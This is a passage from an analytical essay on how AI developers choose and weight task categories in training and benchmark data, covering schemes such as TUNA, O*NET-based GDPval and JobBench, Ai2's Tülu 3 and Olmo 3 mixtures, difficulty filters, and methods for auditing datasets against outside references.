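A developer can also build the categories from what people ask chatbots. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, did this by hand at Google Research. They read 1,193 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT, and considered what the user was asking the system to do in each one.

Three researchers started with 200 conversations, 50 of which all three read to compare notes. They went through another 200 together, and the first author read 499 more. They then searched earlier research for kinds of request that were mostly missing from their sample, such as questions about the news and attempts to find something half-remembered. When the first author tried the scheme on 294 new conversations, every message fitted it and no new high-level category emerged.

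The scheme, called TUNA, has 57 types of request under 14 strategies and six broad modes. It's much more detailed than InstructGPT's list, and it includes things most task lists leave out, such as greeting the chatbot, correcting it or telling it about one's situation. The carer's message would count as a request for new content, but TUNA also has a category for the part where she explains what her father needs each day. A developer could use that category to check whether the assistant makes good use of such explanations.

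TUNA deliberately leaves out the topic of a request and the reason for it. It puts a letter to a benefits office in the same category as a letter to a supplier, so a developer can't use it to tell whether care or dissent is missing from the training data. Shelby and colleagues pointed out that people can make the same request for very different reasons, and they suggested combining TUNA with schemes that sort by subject.

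Reading by hand also limits how much anyone can read. Suppose a kind of request makes up a fraction p of all conversations. The chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 1,193 conversations has about a 30% chance of missing something that appears in one conversation in 1,000, and an 89% chance of missing something that appears in one in 10,000. With a popular assistant, one conversation in 10,000 can still involve a great many people. Such omissions matter less for TUNA, whose categories are broad and don't depend on topic, than they would for a list of subjects drawn from a sample of the same size.

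The choice of logs matters too. WildChat's creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations, and ShareGPT held conversations that people had chosen to share. Someone asking about her father's medical notes has good reason to keep that conversation out of both.

Microsoft also used WildChat, even though it has far more conversations of its own. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company sorts requests to M365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. The researchers used software to propose categories from WildChat, then merged these with a set from Microsoft's product managers. The managers' categories were meant to make the scheme relevant to the product, and presumably include tasks like managing meetings, which few people would do in a public chatbot.

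There are good reasons to draw categories from both product managers and usage logs. Product managers know what the product can do, and the logs contain uses they might not have thought of. But the managers' job is to make a product that companies will buy, so they have a reason to focus on the uses companies care about.

Counts and colleagues then had a language model apply the scheme to 175,274 requests from one week in February 2026. Looking things up and improving existing text made up nearly 60%. About 8% were ambiguous or went into the residual category, slightly more than summarising, planning and meetings put together. To protect privacy, nobody at Microsoft read the conversations, and the researchers reported only figures that covered at least five users at five customer organisations. These limits seem right for people's work messages, but they also mean that nobody could look through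 the requests in the 8%.

Logs from an office product are a particularly bad place to look for dissent. An employee who wants help with a complaint about her manager or a leaflet for a union drive would be unwise to use software her employer pays for. If such requests are rare in Copilot's logs, caution could explain it as easily as lack of interest.

Microsoft's scheme is for describing use, and nothing in the paper connects it to training data. But such a scheme can easily be applied to training data, as Ai2's use of OpenAI's ChatGPT taxonomy shows.

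### Starting from jobs

People who distrust chat logs often turn to O*NET, mainly because it comes from the US government and not from an AI company. It covers badly paid jobs, such as home health aide, as well as prestigious ones, such as surgeon. It also links to employment and wage figures, so researchers can compare what people do with AI to what they do at work.

Besides unpaid work like the carer's, O*NET largely misses work that nearly everybody does but few people have as their official job. Counts and colleagues found that editing documents made up a far larger share of Copilot use than of the estimated work in banking, consulting and manufacturing. They attributed the gap to O*NET treating editing as part of the job for only a few occupations, such as copy editors. Hardly any of the editing that people do in other jobs is counted. O*NET probably also misses filling in forms and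 chasing offices for somebody else.

Nobody can test a model on every occupation, so whoever uses O*NET has to choose among them. For the test of professional work described in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it picked the occupations that people do mainly on a computer and whose workers earn the most in total. To decide which occupations are done mainly on a computer, the team classified each one's O*NET tasks, giving more weight to those that O*NET rates as relevant, important and frequent. It selected 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

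OpenAI started with the largest sectors because it couldn't afford to collect tasks for all of them, and OpenAI has said that later versions will cover more. As a rule for spending a limited budget, this is clear and easy to check, which is more than one can say for most category schemes. It still ranks people. An occupation's total wages are

number of workers × average wage

so 500,000 aides on $30,000 a year count exactly as much as 100,000 lawyers on $150,000. (These numbers are invented.) Each lawyer counts as much as five aides. A large, badly paid occupation can still get in on numbers alone, but then it has to pass the computer test, and a job that consists of washing and lifting people won't. GDPval includes registered nurses and social workers who work with children and families. It has no home health aides, although they belong to one of the largest occupations in the United States.

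*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) has since added 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, bringing the total to 80 occupations. The additions include bioinformatics scientists, environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The new tasks are also harder. A typical expert needs about four hours for one, compared with a little over two for a GDPval task. This is a real gain in coverage, but the named occupations still involve professional, document-heavy and fairly well-paid work.

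### Asking workers what they want to hand over

Another way to choose among jobs is to ask the people who do them. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports a survey in which more than 1,500 American workers rated how much they would like AI to take over the O*NET tasks in their own occupations. The survey ran from January to May 2025, and the researchers put the answers in a database called WORKBank. Workers were generally positive about automation, especially for repetitive tasks they considered low in value.

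Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, built a test on these answers. They objected that GDPval and similar tests measure how well AI can replace people, and wanted to measure how well it can do the parts of a job that people would be glad to get rid of. In their example of a reporter, the GDPval task is to edit a story from sources already assembled. The reporters in WORKBank most wanted help checking facts against reference materials, so the JobBench task is to find which communities are at risk, using several years of water-quality data, government guidance and other records.

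That is good evidence that asking different people produces different categories. But the workers' wishes were only one of several filters. Li, Feng and colleagues took occupations whose average score was above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, ranked them by total wages, and ended up with 35. Within those, they kept only duties that a model could do digitally and that they could support with files and evaluate. Experts recruited online then drafted the tasks, with AI help, and broke each one into about 36 yes-or-no checks.

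Finally, they ran several AI agents on each task and kept the task only if the agents between them satisfied more than 90% of its scoring rules. This is a reasonable way to catch scoring rules that are broken or impossible to satisfy. It also removes sensible tasks that were beyond every agent they tried, so a job that workers badly want done could drop out because AI is still bad at it.

The final test has 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set. On the harder half, the best result in May 2026 was 45.9%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 42.7%, and no model from another company got above 19%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so these scores are out of date.

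JobBench's 35 occupations come from ten of the US government's occupational groups. None of the ten is healthcare, healthcare support, personal care or social services. The occupations closest to care work are medical secretaries, emergency dispatchers and health services managers. So JobBench, which starts from what workers want, includes less care work than GDPval, which starts from economic value.

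This could be because too few care workers answered the survey, because their duties failed the digital filter, or because they said they would rather do the work themselves. That last reason would justify leaving a duty out of a test of automation, but not out of an assistant's training, because people often want help with work they don't want to hand over. A nurse may want to comfort a frightened patient herself and still like some advice on what to say. WORKBank's question about handing tasks over doesn't measure whether workers want that kind of help, and neither WORKBank nor JobBench surveyed patients.

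### The designers' own work, and what companies publish

The people who design these schemes tend to be researchers, engineers and product managers, and like the Iowa nurses, they may cover their own kind of work best. Li, Feng and colleagues offer some evidence from the AI field, though it concerns research topics rather than category schemes. They had a language model match 3,516 abstracts of papers about AI agents, and 2,283 descriptions of AI startups, to JobBench's 35 occupations. Computer and information research scientist was the occupation researchers favoured most compared with startups, with a share 20.5 percentage points higher among the papers.

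AI researchers write a lot about how AI can help people in their own field. Some of this is surely an artefact, since a model may label almost any paper about AI as relevant to people who do AI research. Startups leaned toward customer service and financial management, where there is more money to be made. Both tendencies are understandable, but if the same people draw up lists of task types, an outsider would want to know who they are and what they had in mind.

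Outsiders mostly can't find out which task categories the best-known assistants were trained on. In 2022 OpenAI published its ten categories, their shares, a survey of its contractors and an account of how its waitlist had skewed the data. The developers of open models, such as Ai2 and NVIDIA, still publish detailed lists of what they train on. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish studies of how people use their assistants, with categories and percentages, but disclose much less about training. OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 describes the training data as public internet text, material from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 has a similar description. Neither report lists the types of task in the data.

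## Setting how much data each category gets

Developers who have chosen their categories must still decide how many examples each one should get. The best public record of how they decide comes from Ai2, which has documented two generations of its training recipe and released the data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 turned Meta's Llama 3.1 models into assistants. The newer recipe, *Olmo 3*, produced a reasoning model that learns mostly from maths and coding, and an "Instruct" model that answers without reasoning at length first. Ai2 intended the Instruct model for everyday use, citing research that people mostly ask chatbots for advice and information, so its mixture is the fairer one to compare with Tülu 3's.

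### Two published mixtures

The table below shows the total number of instruction examples in each mixture. Precise instruction following means obeying instructions that a program can check, such as "write exactly three paragraphs". For Olmo 3, Ai2 counts these examples together with general chat, but it also lists the datasets, so the two can be separated.

| Category | Tülu 3 | Share | Olmo 3 Instruct | Share |
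|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 334,252 | 35.6% | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% | 309,538 | 14.4% |
| Safety | 110,983 | 11.8% | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% | – | – |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3.2% | 136,833 | 6.4% |
| Science | – | – | 103,825 | 4.8% |
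| Other | – | – | 793,083 | 36.9% |
| Total | 939,344 | | 2,152,112 | |

Maths and problems that probably exercise much the same skills make up 34% of the data, about the same share as maths had in 2024. The maths category itself dropped from over a third to an eighth. The similar problems are 310,572 "verifiable reasoning" problems and 159,882 logic puzzles, which make up most of the new "Other" category. Another 227,579 examples in "Other" teach the model to use tools such as web search. Anyone can look at what is in this "Other" category, unlike InstructGPT's.

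Ai2 used almost the same number of safety examples both times, but safety's share fell by more than half because the rest of the data had grown. Ai2 also dropped the knowledge recall category and moved its largest dataset, nearly 90,000 examples from FLAN (the collection of older research tasks), to "Other".

A request like the carer's appeal letter would most likely be in general chat, which is mainly WildChat in both mixtures. WildChat grew from 100,000 examples to 302,406, and its share of the mixture rose from 10.6% to 14.1%. Neither table breaks these examples down by subject.

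### From a low score to more data

Ai2 didn't fix Tülu 3's shares in advance. They came out of a loop that Lambert and colleagues describe in enough detail to write down as steps:

1. Name the core skills. The team chose knowledge recall, reasoning, maths, coding, instruction following, general chat and safety, partly because open models often lagged behind in them.
2. Attach benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Maths got two, one of school word problems (GSM8K) and one of competition problems (MATH). General chat got one, AlpacaEval.
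3. Find the lagging scores. The team trained Llama 3.1 on its previous dataset, Tülu 2, and compared the result with the best models around.
4. For each lagging skill, find the mixture that scores highest on that skill, ignoring all the others. This shows roughly how good the model could get.
5. Combine those mixtures, retrain, and keep adding or removing datasets to bring up whatever still lags.
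6. Judge the overall result by the plain average of all twelve benchmark scores.

Where public data fell short, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more. To keep the results varied, they used about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a maths problem, a coding problem or a precise instruction to suit each person. Even a description of a home carer would have produced one of these three. This process produced about two thirds of Tülu 3's maths prompts. So maths has such a large share at least partly because the team saw room to improve the scores and generated 220,000 problems.

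The loop improves the skills on the list. Moving from Tülu 2's instruction data to Tülu 3's raised the smaller model's score for following precise instructions from 42.3 to 72.8 and its competition maths score from 14.0 to 31.5. Its AlpacaEval score rose only from 8.9 to 12.4, though later preference training took it above 30.

The last step puts a number on each skill's importance. If Δ₁ to Δ₁₂ are the changes in the twelve scores after the team adds a dataset, then

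change in the average = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₂) / 12

Each benchmark has a weight of one twelfth, so a skill's weight depends on how many benchmarks it has. Knowledge recall has three, so it counts for a quarter of the total. Coding has two, but both use the same Python problems, and the second just checks the answers more thoroughly. Those problems therefore count twice as much as safety, which is an average of six tests, and twice as much as AlpacaEval. This doesn't imply that anyone at Ai2 thinks coding is twice as important as safety, since equal averaging is the obvious default and any other weighting would also have needed defending.

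Suppose the team added 5,000 appeal letters, and the model's appeal letters improved by 30 points on some scale while one maths score fell by 0.6. The average would fall by 0.05 and wouldn't reflect the better letters. A need that no benchmark measures has no weight in this loop unless meeting it also changes a benchmark score. Appeal letters might well change the AlpacaEval score a little, since AlpacaEval uses requests meant to resemble real ones.

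Ai2 also kept a second set of benchmarks that the team didn't look at during development. This set can show that a model has learned to pass one maths test without getting better at maths. But it covers the same skills as the first set (minus safety), so it can't reveal that a skill is missing from the list.

People can still overrule the loop. Tülu 3 has 100,000 multilingual examples even though none of its twelve benchmarks tests other languages, so somebody must have thought they were worth including. With Olmo 3, Ai2 deliberately accepted lower scores. Training the Instruct version to be brief lowered its results on some benchmarks, especially in maths, but staff almost always preferred the shorter answers in "vibe tests", where they put their own questions to the model. Ai2 kept the answers short, which *Olmo 3* describes as "a conscious decision to prioritize usability". Tests like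 these let a need shape the training data even if no benchmark measures it, provided someone on the staff thinks to ask about it.

Reports from 2026 describe versions of the same loop. The *A.X K2 Technical Report*, on a Korean model, describes testing the model periodically during training and adding data based on the results. *ZGCM-1* reports that too much long reasoning in the mixture made the model worse at following instructions, so the team adjusted the proportions and tested again. They could correct the mistake because they measured instruction following.

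### Rewards that a program can check

The final stage of Tülu 3's training narrows the list further. Lambert and colleagues called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. InstructGPT's reward model had to guess how much a contractor would like an answer. Here a program checks the answer instead:

v(x, y) = 10 if answer y to request x is correct, and 0 otherwise

The training keeps InstructGPT's penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model. This method is attractive because a program that compares two numbers is hard to exploit. The team tried adding a reward model's score to the program's, but this mostly made the results noisier.

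But the method needs tasks that a program can check. Tülu 3 used 29,946 prompts at this stage: 7,473 from GSM8K's training questions, 7,500 from MATH's, and 14,973 requests with constraints modelled on IFEval, a benchmark for following precise instructions. All three groups are built around benchmarks that also count towards the average. The team left harder kinds of checking to future work, so it excluded requests without a checkable answer.

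Some everyday writing can be included in the training data as precise instructions, but only its countable features earn points. For example, a strike leaflet with the required three paragraphs gets ten points whether or not it would persuade anyone.

On the smaller model, this stage raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and the IFEval score from 81.1 to 82.4, but the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Some trial runs scored even higher on GSM8K and IFEval but tended to do worse on other evaluations.

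For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 added coding and general chat to this stage, with a language model judging the chat answers. Chat makes up 20% of the prompts for the smaller reasoning model and 29% for the Instruct version. These figures slightly overstate the share of everyday requests, because part of the "general chat" is college-level exam questions with known answers. WildChat requests make up 7% of all prompts for the reasoning model and 11% for Instruct.

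Ai2 had a practical reason to include chat data. When the team trained only on precise instructions, higher IFEval scores went along with lower AlpacaEval scores, a problem Ai2 could see only because it had a chat benchmark. Mixing in the other categories let the model improve at precise instructions without getting worse at chat.

### What filters for difficulty and quality remove

Within a category, developers also choose which requests to keep, and they usually prefer difficult ones. For example, if a home care aide who is running late asks for a two-line text to let a client's daughter know, several common filters would probably drop the request because it's simple.

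Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential early filter in *#INSTAG*. They had ChatGPT label the requests in 17 public datasets, with no fixed list of tags and no limit on how many each request could get. They defined a dataset's diversity as the fraction of all tags it covers, and its complexity as the average number of tags per request. One request for the code behind a blog got five tags, including "web development" and "error handling", while the aide's text might get one or two.

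Their method picks training data by taking the requests with the most tags first and keeping each one that adds a new tag. Models trained on just 6,000 examples chosen this way beat several trained on far more data on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. This is decent evidence that varied, demanding requests are efficient to train on, but it doesn't show whether the models got better or worse at simple requests.

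ChatGPT produced over 100,000 different tags, and Lu and colleagues removed every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Most of the removed tags were presumably odd wordings of common ones, but a tag for a rare need would also be rare, and this step would remove it too. A request can remain in the data under its other tags, but the measure of diversity no longer reflects what was unusual about it.

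A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used a similar idea in 2024 to build Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chatbots. They took about 200,000 requests that people had typed into a public website for comparing chatbots and had a language model check each one against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. They kept requests that met at least six, and chose 500 of those for the benchmark. The aide's text is specific and certainly has a real-world application, but it would fail most of the other criteria. The carer's appeal letter could do quite well, since it's long, involves the benefits rules and has a problem to solve. Filters like these are more likely to remove a request because it is simple than because it is about care.

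The Berkeley team reasonably wanted to tell strong models apart, and requests that every model handles well don't help with that. But when developers choose training data to raise their scores on such a benchmark, they end up using its rule for selecting test requests to decide whom the assistant should serve.

Newer filters measure difficulty by having a model try the task. For the smaller reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, Ai2 had the model answer each reinforcement learning prompt eight times and removed the prompts it got right more than 62.5% of the time. The training algorithm gives some justification for this. It scores each answer by comparing its reward r with the average reward r̄ of all eight answers to the same prompt:

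A = r − r̄

If all eight answers are right, A is zero for every one and the model learns nothing. The model could still learn from a prompt it gets right six times out of eight, but Ai2 filtered such prompts out so it could use its limited computing power on harder ones. For the Instruct version, which was meant for ordinary use, Ai2 skipped this filter and used easier maths and coding problems.

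Other teams filter on the response. The *ZGCM-1* team kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 reasoning examples, or 58%, after checks that included whether the reasoning was substantively useful, so a correct answer wasn't enough. This requirement would be strange for a quick question that needs no reasoning, but the filter applied only to the reasoning part of their data.

The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), which covers an assistant for European Portuguese, describes removing "problematic" instructions from WildChat, following a 2025 method called RIP. The method evaluates a request using the answers that models give it. It flags the request if the worse of two answers is very bad, or much worse than the better one. This catches a lot of gibberish, but it could also catch a clear request about something that models don't yet handle well.

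Some filtering of chat logs is hard to object to. In a 57,819-sample draft of Olmo 3's chat data, four characters from one video game made 4,560 appearances, because some WildChat users love role-play. To balance the data, Ai2 limited each character to ten appearances.

### Categories in preference data

Preference data has its own category shares. In the preference data for *Olmo 3* Instruct, chat and precise instructions make up 28% of the 259,922 prompts, coding 16%, science 13%, and maths and safety about 10% each. Another 9% is in a category called "Not used in SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), which is based on whether the prompts had been used before, not on what people wanted.

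Ai2 started with a nearly random sample of its prompts and tried adding and removing categories. It then made nine candidate mixtures based on what it called "expert intuition" from those experiments, and chose the final one by testing. The team had earlier capped WildChat at 35% of the mix, and a footnote suggests it did so because of what it saw while reading WildChat prompts for a month.

Tests don't always separate the candidate mixtures clearly. For Tülu 3's smaller model, Lambert and colleagues chose a preference mixture with an average score of 61.99 over the best they had tried, which scored 62.27, because it did better on precise instructions. In the fine-tuning stage, changing only the random seed, which controls things like the order of the examples, moved the average by 0.3 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger one. If preference training is nearly as noisy, many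 small decisions about each category's share could have gone the other way on a rerun.

The way developers label preferences can also make models worse at simple requests. Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers. In about a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged for Ai2's Olmo 3 data, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs may send the aide a page of advice on professional communication when she needs two lines. For chat, Ai2 therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

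Public collections of human preferences use even broader categories. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, released in 2025, has about 40,000 comparisons in four groups: general requests (46%), code (22%), multilingual requests (20%) and STEM (12%). Code and STEM have their own groups, while an appeal letter, a strike leaflet and the aide's text all count as "general" if they're in English. A developer who learned that a model was weak on general requests wouldn't know which kind to work on.

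Developers test reward models with benchmarks as well. RewardBench 2, which Ai2 released in 2025, gives a reward model several answers to each request and checks whether it scores the right one highest. Its 1,865 requests fall into six categories: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, "focus" (whether an answer stays on topic) and "ties" (questions with several equally good answers). The overall score is the plain average of the six category scores, so the 102 requests in "ties" together count as much as the 495 in "focus".

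Most of its requests come from real users, which is a strength. But apart from maths, the categories mostly describe ways an answer can be good or bad, rather than what people are asking about. A reward model could do well in all six and still be poor at judging advice for carers.

### Why maths and coding get so much

Some of the imbalance comes from differences in how many prompts are available. Lambert and colleagues started with 23.3 million prompts, 94% of them from a single maths dataset that other researchers had generated. They used 50,000 of that dataset's 22 million prompts, but all 9,500 available from No Robots, which paid annotators wrote by hand. If they had used every available prompt, maths would have had far more than its 35.6% share.

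Developers also hope that maths and code teach a model to reason in general, which would help with benefits rules as well as equations. The evidence is mixed. Before training the Instruct version of *Olmo 3*, Ai2 trained the model on its reasoning data, which is mostly maths and coding. The resulting model averaged 47.8 across ten scores, compared with 44.5 for a model that skipped this step. It did better at competition maths and at following precise instructions, but its score on AlpacaEval, which rates chat answers, barely changed, from 27.0 to 27.1.

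Training data for one skill can also affect another in unexpected ways. In a smaller experiment, adding precise-instruction data to a base mixture raised the GSM8K maths score from 30.1 to 42.2, slightly more than adding maths data did. Adding maths data lowered the score for precise instructions from 61.7 to 54.0.

Hard skills may need more examples. When Lambert and colleagues trained on larger and larger samples of their data, the score on GSM8K, a maths test, rose substantially all the way up to the full set, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. This gives a developer a reason to keep adding maths that is unrelated to whose needs are more important. To run the same experiment with appeal letters, the developer would need a way to score them.

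Other developers divide their data very differently. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese model with a version that answers without long reasoning. In the instruction data for that version, general instruction following makes up 80% of the text, maths 3% and coding 0.3%. The team kept all the general instructions but dropped examples with a quality score below 4.5 from every other category.

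A category's share also isn't the same as its influence on the model. Take a maths solution of 1,000 tokens and the aide's text message of 50. Let l₁ and l₂ be the model's total error on each, and n₁ and n₂ their lengths. Training software can combine them in two ways:

(l₁ + l₂) / (n₁ + n₂)  or  ½ (l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂)

The formula on the left counts every token equally, which gives the maths solution 95% of the weight. The one on the right counts every example equally, so each example gets half. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used software library could switch between the two depending on how it split up the work. They chose to count every token equally because this generally gave better scores. Under that rule, categories with long answers count for more than their share of the examples, and quick everyday requests count for less.

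In preference data, giving a category a bigger share can even lower the model's scores in that category. When Ai2 gave coding half of a 100,000-prompt mixture for Olmo 3, one coding score fell from 68.5 to 51.7. Giving half to maths slightly lowered the maths score, and giving half to chat slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score. These results show the mismatch Ai2 noticed between a prompt's category and the area in which the model improves. Two answers to a coding question, for instance, might differ mainly in how clearly they explain the code.

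## Auditing a scheme for missing categories

Ai2's published tables give coding 15.1% of Tülu 3's instruction data, but they can't show whether that is a lot. To judge it, someone has to compare the data with an outside measure, such as what people ask chatbots or what they do for a living. This kind of comparison is an audit, and it can be done as a routine procedure:

1. Choose a reference distribution, an outside measure of needs with its own categories and shares. Chat logs, employment figures, time-use studies and surveys are the usual candidates.
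2. Map the dataset's examples onto the reference's categories. With a large dataset, this usually means having a language model label a sample.
3. Have people check some of the labels by hand.
4. Compute coverage and representation ratios.
5. Repeat with a second reference that has different faults.

The auditor uses the reference's categories in step 2 because the dataset's own categories can only find what they already have a place for. Coverage is then

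coverage = (reference categories with at least one example) / (all reference categories)

and the representation ratio for a category c is

R_c = d_c / q_c

where d_c is the category's share of the dataset and q_c is its share of the reference. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match, and a ratio of 0.5 means the dataset has half as much as the reference would suggest. An auditor needs both measures, because a single question about home care among a million examples is enough for coverage. If q_c is zero, as it is for unpaid care in employment figures, the ratio doesn't exist, and an auditor who leaves that row out of the table has hidden the gap.

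The hand check matters most for small categories. Suppose 300 of 100,000 examples are about benefits appeals. A model labels 270 of them correctly, but it also puts about 500 of the other examples (0.5%) in the same category. It has labelled more than 99% of the dataset correctly, yet nearly two thirds of the examples it labelled "benefits appeals" are about something else. Checking a random sample of the whole dataset would probably miss this, so the auditor should also check a sample from each category.

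### Coding in Tülu 3

For a first reference, take OpenAI's 2025 study of its own users, *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its title with the four-country study mentioned earlier but is a different paper. The researchers used language models to sort about 1.1 million conversations, and nobody on the team read the messages. As the HBS AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* reports, programming made up 4.2% of messages in June 2025. So

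R_coding = 15.1 / 4.2 ≈ 3.6

This suggests that Tülu 3 has more than three times as much coding as its users would ask for if they asked for the same things as ChatGPT's users, but the figure is only a rough guide.

Ai2's and OpenAI's shares measure different things. Ai2 counted training prompts and assigned each whole dataset to a category, so programming questions in WildChat count as general chat. OpenAI's researchers classified individual messages, using up to ten earlier ones as context. Someone fixing a program might send twenty messages about a problem that would be one example in a training set.

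The study also covered only consumer accounts. OpenAI still publishes such figures, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that leaving out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, probably understates technical use. If many programmers have moved to Codex, the true share of coding is higher than 4.2% and the ratio is lower than 3.6.

A second reference gives a very different answer. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. A third reference is US employment, where the same occupations accounted for 4% according to the June edition (Anthropic, 2026).

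| Reference | Share | Ratio for Tülu 3's coding data |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages, June 2025 | 4.2% | 3.6 |
| US employment | 4% | 3.8 |
| Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 | 35% | 0.43 |

The occupational group is broader than programming, so the lower two rows are rougher than the top one. But the same dataset has either far too much coding or less than half of what it needs, depending on whose users the auditor has in mind. The ratio doesn't mean much until someone decides, separately from the audit, whom the model is for.

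### Comparing whole distributions

A ratio describes one category at a time. To measure how far apart two whole distributions are, auditors can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Call the shares in one distribution p_c and in the other q_c, and let m_c be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ p_c log₂(p_c / m_c) + ½ Σ q_c log₂(q_c / m_c)

where the sums run over all the categories and a share of zero adds nothing to its own sum. The result is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no category in common.

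Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, used this measure on a chatbot for students at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. They had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know and collected 322 questions from 89 people. The divergence between the two sets was 0.203 bits. To see how much of that could be chance, they repeatedly drew 165 of the generated questions at random and compared them with the full generated set. The average divergence was 0.016 bits.

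Four of the categories show where the difference came from:

| Category | Students' questions | Generated questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 8.3% | 0.31 |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% | 4.4 |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% | 5.3 |

The annotators built the categories from the students' questions and fixed the list before labelling the generated questions. If they had started with the generated questions, they might not have created an "academic calendar" category, and nobody would have noticed that none of the generated questions belonged in it.

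Generating more questions wouldn't have helped much. A random sample of 165 generated questions already reached 93% of the categories that the full set reached, and further questions mostly covered more documents. Developers who generate training requests from documents or a list of topics could have the same problem, although Kucia and Gawlik were studying test questions. The mismatch also affected a design decision, since the search method that did best on the generated questions was no better than faster methods on the students' questions.

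A single number is less useful for finding rare needs. Given the shares in the table, the class schedule and the academic calendar each add about 0.038 bits to the total, because the measure counts a complete absence heavily. But a need that makes up 0.1% of real requests and is missing from the data adds only 0.0005 bits. An auditor looking for carers' appeals would have to check the individual categories.

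The study was small, and people may write shorter questions in a survey than they would to a chatbot. Still, it shows that a useful check can take little effort. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before putting such a system into use.

### Agent benchmarks against American jobs

A much larger audit compared tests of AI agents with the US labour market. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and mapped a sample of the tasks onto two O*NET classifications. The first has 23 job families, such as legal work or management, which divide into occupations and then into specific tasks. The second has 41 work activities that occur in many jobs, such as "Getting Information". GPT-5 labelled each sampled task with every job family and activity that applied.

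The sample had 10,288 tasks. To save money, the team added tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until that benchmark's coverage had nearly stopped growing. Most of the large benchmarks contributed 300 tasks each, and the largest contributed 860 of its 20,020. This is a sensible way to measure coverage, but the shares describe the sample and could be different for the full set of 72,342 tasks.

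Together the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 work activities (85.4%). Coverage of activities was higher partly because one task can involve several general activities while belonging to a single kind of job. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covered more activities than any other benchmark and tied for the most job families, with only 220 tasks. SWE-bench, a programming test with 2,294 tasks, covered 13% of the job families.

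Most of the effort went into computing, which by the team's count accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Several other families got very little, although a lot of their work happens on computers:

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's June report puts management at 7% of US employment, which would give management a ratio of about 0.2. That ratio is rough because the two teams' employment figures differ. Anthropic puts computing at 4% of employment, compared with the other team's 7.6%. Both used US government data, so they probably weighted it differently, perhaps by how much of each job is digital. Using Anthropic's figure would nearly double computing's ratio.

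Wang and colleagues also describe personal care and service work as underexplored. This is partly because software can't do physical tasks such as bathing someone. They added two robotics benchmarks to represent physical work, but found that many robotics tests have instructions as simple as "pick up trash", and advise caution about their results for physical jobs. A fairer test would look only at the parts of care work that a computer could help with, such as tracking medication or writing to a hospital. The digital share of each job would be a starting point.

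The tasks were also unevenly spread across work activities. Many involved getting information or working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how important the activity is to it. Dealing with other people, which O*NET treats as a whole group of activities, got very little attention even though it is part of most jobs.

The team's explanation is that benchmark designers, for convenience, favour work with clear written instructions and easily verified results. This fits Ai2's experience with rewards, where a program could check maths but not a persuasive letter. It also explains the neglect of management better than status would, because managers are well paid and powerful.

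Agreement in the hand checks was decent, though the paper describes the checks in two ways. The main text reports 90.9% agreement for job families and 89.3% for activities on 90 examples, while an appendix reports 92% and 93% on 20 examples from each benchmark. Some disagreements had no clear answer. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media or to computing. GPT-5 also failed to place 8.8% of the tasks in any job family, which is more than it placed in management, engineering and law combined. It would have been worth reading those tasks to see what they had in common.

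All of this evidence is about benchmarks, not training sets. Developers use benchmarks to choose training data, as Ai2's loop shows, so a category missing from benchmarks is more likely to be missing from training data too. But a developer could train a model on thousands of management or care tasks that no public benchmark includes, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

### The values in preference data

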